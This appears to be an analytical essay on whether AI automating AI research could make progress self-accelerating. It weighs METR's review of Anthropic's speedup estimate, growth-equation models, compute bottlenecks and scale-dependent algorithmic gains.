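Whether the figure is slightly above or below two matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

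In its public August risk report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

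METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

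METR's "plausible" seems about right. The policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR's doubling is relative to a period that included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, so the multiple would be lower against the policy's baseline. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waits for an estimate clearly above the threshold could easily cross it months before finding out.

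### A jump, a faster pace, or a pace that keeps rising

A one-time improvement can look like a lasting acceleration for a while. Suppose two companies' scores have each been rising by 10 points a year. The first company finds a method that adds 10 points at once, and its score then goes on rising by 10 a year. The second company's score starts rising by 20 a year. After one year, both have gained 20 points. After two years, the first has gained 30 and the second 40.

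Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with little change in pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that explanation less convincing because they continue the steeper rise. Including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

But a steady rise of 20 points a year is not self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. Even the steady rise may not last. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so its staff's uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.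 If the uplift stayed at 10x for several years, progress would gradually slow.

METR's findings persuaded Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) that full automation of AI research is considerably closer, because AI is already better at the work and improving faster than Davidson had realised. They raised Davidson's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. A doubling of the pace that comes mostly from extra labour is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute would cancel nearly all the benefit, but compute could still become the limit at three or five times the old pace.

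*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. However, Anthropic reached its present pace while computing power was growing quickly. Kwa puts that growth at about threefold a year, which in Greenblatt's formula would multiply the effective research input by about 1.6 each year even if AI gave researchers no further help. Data from such a period can show that progress has sped up, but not whether it would keep speeding up if compute stopped growing.

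## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Suppose AI systems did all the research at an AI company, and the company stopped adding staff and chips. Progress could slow down even if each generation of systems did research better than the last. Say the systems take a year to double the efficiency of the company's training methods. They have used up the easier ideas, so the second doubling takes twice as much research. The systems that come out of the first doubling get 1.5 times as much research done per month, so the second doubling takes 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33 years. If the same pattern continues, the third takes about 1.8 years.

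If each doubling instead made the systems 2.3 times as productive, the second doubling would take about ten months and the third about nine. Automation is complete in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the automated researchers improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

### Jones's growth equation

Economists had a way to describe this race long before AI systems did any research. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for productivity growth in a whole economy, and researchers now apply it to single technologies, including software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

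$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. $I$ is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much more gets done when more people work at the same time, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

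If $\beta = 1$ and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. To keep growth steady, the company has to keep adding researchers. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input.

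### Adding AI to the equation

In Jones's equation, better technology does not increase the number of researchers. But AI systems can do research themselves, so Cunningham and colleagues add the feedback loop described earlier, in which greater algorithmic efficiency improves AI capability, which in turn increases research effort. Research effort, $R$, combines human work, AI work and the computing power for experiments.

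The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Write $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ for the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ for the response of research effort to capability. If both are constant, research effort grows in proportion to $A^{\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}$. Putting that in place of $I$ gives

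$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\;-\;\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ only if the exponent is positive. Dividing through by $\beta$ gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If it is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last.

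Something similar may have happened with people. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that more people meant more farmers and more ideas about farming, so the food supply could grow faster than the population. The world's population was about 200 million in year 0, and its next five doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

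### Putting in numbers

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index behind Anthropic's AECI, and treat each extra point as the same proportional gain. The choice of scale doesn't affect the answer, because a scale on which capability responded twice as strongly to efficiency would make research effort respond half as strongly to capability.

For the return to research they use 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For capability's response to efficiency they use 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then becomes

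$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of that period and, based on Anthropic's staff survey, a fourfold uplift by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product is $1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.59$, well short of 1. It would reach 1 only if research productivity had risen nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

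The product, $P$, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta(1-P)}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows the case where $\beta = 1$, the simplest value, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Product | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI adds nothing to research) | 2 | About 510 years |
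| 0.59 | 1.33 | About 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. At 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 times the length of the first, or just under four years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so one of the three numbers would have to fall before then.

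A loop that falls well short of the condition can still matter a great deal, since a product of 0.59 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement from centuries to decades. Every row also assumes that the company stops adding people and chips. As long as those inputs keep tripling each year, progress can continue at full speed with a product of 0.59 or even 0.

The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. Davidson and a co-author use a value of about 0.25 in a model discussed below. With that value and a product of 0.59, each doubling would take only 7% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take about 7 years instead of 25. A slowdown that gradual would be hard to tell from steady growth for quite a while.

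### How solid are the three numbers?

Two growth rates determine the return to research, and neither is certain. Cunningham and colleagues take the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study of how models are first trained on text. Another study they cite finds gains of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues also give a figure of 10 times for all the methods that go into a model, which they attribute to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The next table shows how each estimate changes the result if everything else stays the same.

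| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.23 |

So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on which published estimate you use. The estimates cover different periods and parts of the work, and I would not read the bottom row as evidence that the condition already holds.

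Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI systems makes up 10% of a company's research spending and grows 100-fold a year while everything else triples, the return would be about 0.76 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much companies spend on running AI systems for research, and because their figure for algorithmic efficiency predates the boom in coding agents.

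The 6.5 is the best-measured of the three numbers. It comes from comparing the index scores of many models with the computing power used to train them, and the relationship has been close to a straight line (on a logarithmic scale for compute) over a wide range. But it measures the response to training compute, so using it for algorithmic efficiency assumes that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling the chips. The two may not be interchangeable, because some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones.

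The 9% is the weakest figure. It relies on a fourfold uplift reported by staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift would give a product of about 0.37. Both uplift figures are for people's output, which rises by more than research effort as a whole.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the same number. They work out how many extra copies of an AI system one point of capability is worth, then multiply by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. Data from 2023 imply that a point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI systems to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. Outsiders have no data on the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. If so,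 the true response is probably well below 9%.

This second method treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one, which seems wrong for research. No number of copies of GPT-2 could debug a training run. The data also predate coding agents, so they may badly understate the value of a gain in capability today.

### Is the loop getting stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues believe that newer improvements in AI add more to research productivity than earlier ones did. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which did almost nothing. They also point to OpenAI's 100-fold increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up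 from 50% for models released in 2025.

If the response is rising, an average over 16 points understates its current level. For example, if the first ten points raised productivity by 50% and the last six supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those six would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published the data to check this, but such a split is plausible because most of the rise in Anthropic's code output came in about six months.

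There is also evidence of steeply diminishing returns. METR compared what people and agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model. Based on contributors' accounts, human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and a co-author suggest that agents quickly use up the easy improvements and then find almost nothing more.

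The simple condition leaves out a second loop. AI research also makes models cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies on the same chips, and the extra copies can do more research. This loop adds to the one that runs through capability, so the two together could exceed 1 even if neither did alone. But if agents stop finding improvements after a few thousand dollars, as METR's result suggests, extra copies add little. The company then has to wait for a better model, which has to find harder improvements.

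### Why Forethought's estimate is higher

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, are more bullish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider a company where AI has already automated all AI research and the supply of chips has stopped growing. They define $r$ to cover the whole loop, so it is comparable to the product in the condition above. They start with a measured value, adjust it five times and arrive at a median of 1.2.

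| Step | $r$ after the step |
|---|---|
| Past gains in training efficiency for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy ideas at ever-larger scales of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

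Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The doubling in the second row comes from small machine learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median, and give a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate. That 60% adds no evidence beyond the range itself, because spreading the probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale already puts 58% of it above 1.

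The starting value of 1.4 is not far from the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. The disagreement comes mostly from the next step, which is how much a doubling of training efficiency adds to research. Davidson and Houlden count it as two doublings of the AI workforce, or nearly three with the improvements made after training. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it raises research effort by only 0.59 of a doubling. The gap is so large because Davidson and Houlden assume that AI does all the work, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI adds when people still do much of it. Both could be right, since the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but strong enough once AI has replaced the researchers.

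Even then, progress accelerates very gently in the median case. In Davidson and Houlden's model, an $r$ of 1.2 makes each doubling take about 97% as long as the one before. Yet they think it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, mostly because of a jump at the start. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and their median guess is that this would immediately make software progress 8 times as fast. Software accounts for half of AI progress in their model, so if the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring about four years' worth of progress. Someone could therefore doubt that $r$ exceeds 1 and still accept a dramatic year or two. Another reason to reject the forecast, whatever the value of $r$, is doubt about the initial jump, perhaps because earlier AI systems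 will already have found the easy improvements.

Other Forethought work gives similar values for the software loop. According to Davidson and colleagues, a review by Eth and Davidson puts $r$ between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for limited compute. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of producing acceleration on its own. They raise that to about 75% if AI also designs better chips and 90% if robots also build them, because the returns from the separate loops add up. All these figures leave out delays people might cause, for example through regulation.

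### Why the historical data can't settle it

Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden consider this the best data available. Davidson and colleagues report that the same research found returns of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. If the Forethought table started from 0.8 instead of 1.4, the same adjustments would give about 0.5.

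Erdil and colleagues are more interested in how hard these numbers are to estimate. For chess, the research input could be the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nobody, and faster growth in the input means a lower estimated return. Leaving out an input, such as the computing power used for experiments, also distorts the estimate. Often, no measure of research input explains the data better than assuming that research input has no effect. Nobody believes that assumption, so this suggests that the data contain very little information about the return.

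Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, show how much depends on the choice of input. When they counted published papers, their central estimates came out above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They then tried OpenAI's own growth rates, weighting compute by its share of research spending, which they guess is about two thirds:

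$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

The numerator is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, equivalent to tripling each year. The denominator uses the growth of compute (about 3.7 times a year) and of staff (about 2.3 times). This estimate is also biased, because it leaves out universities, whose ideas OpenAI uses. Their staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimated return.

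The larger problem comes when compute stops growing. If labour accounts for only a third of the research input, doubling labour alone has a third of the effect of doubling every input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1.

Davidson and Houlden make a smaller cut for the same reason, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three, their estimate would have dropped below 1 before the last step. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as big as the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have never been able to do many more of these experiments. Growth in compute would then explain less of past progress than the spending suggests. This is reasonable, but companies presumably wouldn't spend two thirds of their research money on compute if it mattered so little. I think a cut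 between a quarter and two thirds is most likely, and within that range each improvement could make the next one either easier or harder.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the same historical data will add little. They also doubt the equation itself, which Jones wrote for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. People now use it for a company whose AI workforce might grow a thousandfold. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it gives almost instant progress. In practice, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

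One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Another would test whether algorithms developed on small models still work on large ones. If they do, companies could do more of their research with less computing power. A third would separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better data. Some of these experiments would need as much computing power as a leading company's main training run, so only a few organisations could run them.

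A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the article was reposted, would rather study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how much data a model needs and whether it can keep learning on the job. That would help show when AI could take over the research, but not whether progress would then speed up, which the experiments are meant to test.

As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. They also want a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. For this purpose, the trial would not need to be very precise. Suppose a company gives half of its research teams a new model that scores five points more than the old one. At 9% per point, those teams should do about 1.5 times as much research as the others. To meet the condition,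 they would need to do about 2.2 times as much.

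## What can slow the loop besides the quality of the code?

Suppose coding takes up 60% of the time on a research project, and an agent makes it ten times as fast. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the project needs 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time and finishes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out what they gain from speeding up one part of a machine. When a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the speedup of the whole is

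$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

and it can never exceed $1/(1-p)$. In the example, a second tenfold speedup in coding would make the project only another 13% faster.

The law assumes that the project's mix of work stays the same. Researchers who can produce code with very little effort can change that mix, for instance by trying ten versions of an idea instead of one. But ten versions need ten experiments, and better code does not provide the chips to run them. Human review and judgement also slow research down, but the most common objection to a runaway loop is a shortage of compute for experiments.

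### Why experiments need so many chips

Machine learning researchers can rarely tell from a description whether an idea will work. They have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes before their company commits its chips to a long training run. Anthropic acknowledges that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how fast it can run them.

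AI companies spend less than half of their research compute on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and training models that were never released.

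These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total of about $5 billion from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

### How far can labour replace compute?

Suppose AI gives a company a hundred times as much research labour while its supply of chips stays the same. The result depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. A standard production function with equal weights is

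$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y$ is the pace of research, $K$ is experimental compute and $L$ is labour, and all three start at 1. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$, so a hundredfold rise in labour makes research ten times as fast. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the pace is $1/(0.5 + 0.005)$, or just under 2.

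| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used to convert researchers' uplift into faster research, assumes an elasticity of 1 with slightly different weights. If the true elasticity is lower, the formula overstates the effect of a large uplift. It is hard to tell from small changes which elasticity is right, because doubling labour alone multiplies the pace of research by 1.4 at an elasticity of 1 and by 1.3 at 0.5.

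Estimates from other industries suggest a fairly tight limit on software progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) gives a range equivalent to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at roughly 2 to 100 times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company had.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital typically changed about twofold, and they count extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers will also use them badly until it reorganises. Davidson therefore thinks an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is most likely, and expects compute to matter little until the loop is well advanced. That seems to understate the effect of compute at the lower end of the range. With a thousand times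 the labour, the pace rises about 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83, compared with 32-fold at 1.

A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that the formula's answer depends on the starting balance of labour and compute. If one slow-thinking engineer had all of today's chips, the formula, with an elasticity of around 0.7, would imply that billions of superhuman researchers could work only a few times as fast as that engineer. Existing companies already do far better than that. The ceilings in the table therefore assume that labour and compute are roughly in balance today, which nobody has shown.

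### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. During that time computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee. The estimating equation is

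$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The result was an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute a weak limit.

Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It divides a company's research compute by the compute in its main training runs, which gives the number of experiments the company could run near the size of its leading models. As models grow, each of these experiments takes more chips, so a company can gain many chips without being able to run more experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

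Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data are too weak to show it. Companies don't publish their research compute for each year, so the study assumes it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts experiments, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed. Once the equation controls for training compute, the only differences left to explain are in the number of staff, which includes people who do no research.

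The higher estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling, unlike the other two values. The newer theoretical paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves experimental compute out of its model while noting that it could hold back progress.

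### Getting more out of the same chips

Even with a fixed supply of chips, researchers could learn more from each hour of computing, for example by running smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even with a cap of eight H100 chips, or a cap on total computing equal to what it took to train GPT-2. But among the innovations that did use a lot of compute, the amount required doubled every year. The count also gives all innovations equal weight, though a few may have mattered much more than the others.

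Progress in algorithms also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. AI labour and the number of experiments then both grow, and the production function above no longer has a ceiling. Davidson thinks this seriously weakens the compute objection.

Whitfill and Wu point out that greater efficiency allows more experiments only if the experiments can stay small while the main models grow. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, but algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit on progress from the number of experiments, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because companies also hired many more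 researchers in those years, which may have made up for the missing experiments.

AI agents waste some chip time. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave agents nine research tasks on a simulated GPU and measured how long they took to reach a well-supported answer. The median time was 1.44 times what a more efficient schedule needed. Typical waste may be lower, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time, and most of the more efficient schedules relied on information the agents didn't have. Eliminating this waste would also be a one-time gain.

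Better choices of experiment could save more. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its average. The survey is small, but *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, also supports the idea. Claude Opus 5 scored higher when it did more thinking per run. In the most demanding set-up, it had to produce at least 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it could sit idle during an experiment. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. The extra thinking also uses chips, so a company has to decide how many to take from the experiments.

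Some agents are not yet limited by compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research projects on faster chips with a matched budget and found no consistent improvement. An AI reviewer's average score for the work fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agents' weakness was in designing experiments. If so, better agents could make considerable progress on existing chips, but how much a shortage of chips matters will stay unclear until such agents exist.

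### Progress that depends on scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas help mainly in large models. An influential study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated where that gain came from.

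The researchers took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. When the researchers included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still below 100.

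Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute in either design. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text gives a further 3.7-fold reduction, which also depends on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that they could reconstruct.

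If algorithms improve mainly in this way, a loop running on a fixed supply of chips loses part of what drove past progress. Better algorithms would still help, but without ever larger training runs, their value would stop growing. Researchers could also miss good ideas, because a method that works very well at large scale might look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small trial.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, and the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. The 2024 study found almost no sign that the gains depended on scale, but it fitted statistical models to other people's published results. Gundlach and colleagues trained the competing designs themselves, which is better evidence on this point.

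Their method also gives some reason to think that small experiments can be useful. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage with tiny models by comparing several sizes instead of one. Researchers could use the same method to look for new ideas whose advantage grows with size, although they would miss any whose advantage appears only at much larger sizes.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large models, and illustrate the extreme case with

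$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further achieves nothing until more compute arrives.

They also suggest that this might not stop the loop. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found.

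Scale also affects how fast algorithms appear to improve. In one comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when the baseline is an LSTM, but nothing when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. The forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration project a yearly rate of this kind forward, and part of that rate may come from larger training runs instead of new ideas.

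### Training time and data

However quickly agents finish their research, a new model still takes time to train. Training runs for leading language models have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A run that must finish by a certain date can do more if it starts earlier, but it then has to use older chips and methods. If these improve at a combined continuous rate $g$, the useful computing in a run of length $t$ is proportional to $t\,e^{-gt}$, which is greatest when $t = 1/g$. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is

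$$\frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx 0.71 \text{ years}$$

or 8.6 months. If AI made methods improve ninefold a year, the best length would fall to 4.8 months. Faster research therefore makes shorter runs worthwhile, so new generations can follow each other more quickly, but each gets less computing than a longer run would have given it. Changes to a harness avoid the wait altogether.

A shortage of good data could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. They think filtering probably gives a one-time boost. The data for later training may be easier to expand, they think, partly because AI systems could help build new training environments. Genewein and colleagues also think models might overcome this shortage by learning from their own interactions,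 in simulations or the real world.

Models can generate reliable data most easily where a program can check the result, as in code. They can't generate reliable evidence on whether a medical treatment still works after five years, or whether customers will like a product that does not exist yet. People have to collect such data, sometimes over years. A loop confined to making training more efficient could do without it for a long time, but a system meant to be good at most human work probably could not.

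### Growth spurts

The loop could also speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a growth spurt where AI improves just part of the work. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. If that kernel takes up half of the training time, speeding it up can make training at most 1.33 times as fast.

Even if software efficiency has no ceiling, a spurt can also end because the part that AI improves shrinks to a small share of the compute. If training consists of two parts that need equal compute and AI can improve only one, a 1% gain in that part at first makes training about 0.5% more efficient. Once that part is ten times as efficient, it accounts for only 9% of the remaining compute, so another 1% gain makes training only 0.09% more efficient. If the feedback loop's product began at 1.2, above the threshold for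 self-sustaining acceleration, it would have fallen to about 0.2, even though AI had become no worse at improving that part.

Progress would pick up again if AI learned to improve the other part. But so far, agents have been much better at speeding up existing code than at inventing learning algorithms, so a burst of progress from faster code could well end before they can do that.

### Revenue that buys more chips

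All these limits on compute assume a fixed supply of chips, but better models help to pay for more. They attract customers and investors, whose money buys chips for experiments and larger training runs, which produce even better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within individual companies. Its strength adds to that of the software loop.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Companies can buy compute before they have the revenue to pay for it. In late 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Investors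 were paying for chips because they expected income later. Their money speeds up the loop but makes it depend on their confidence.

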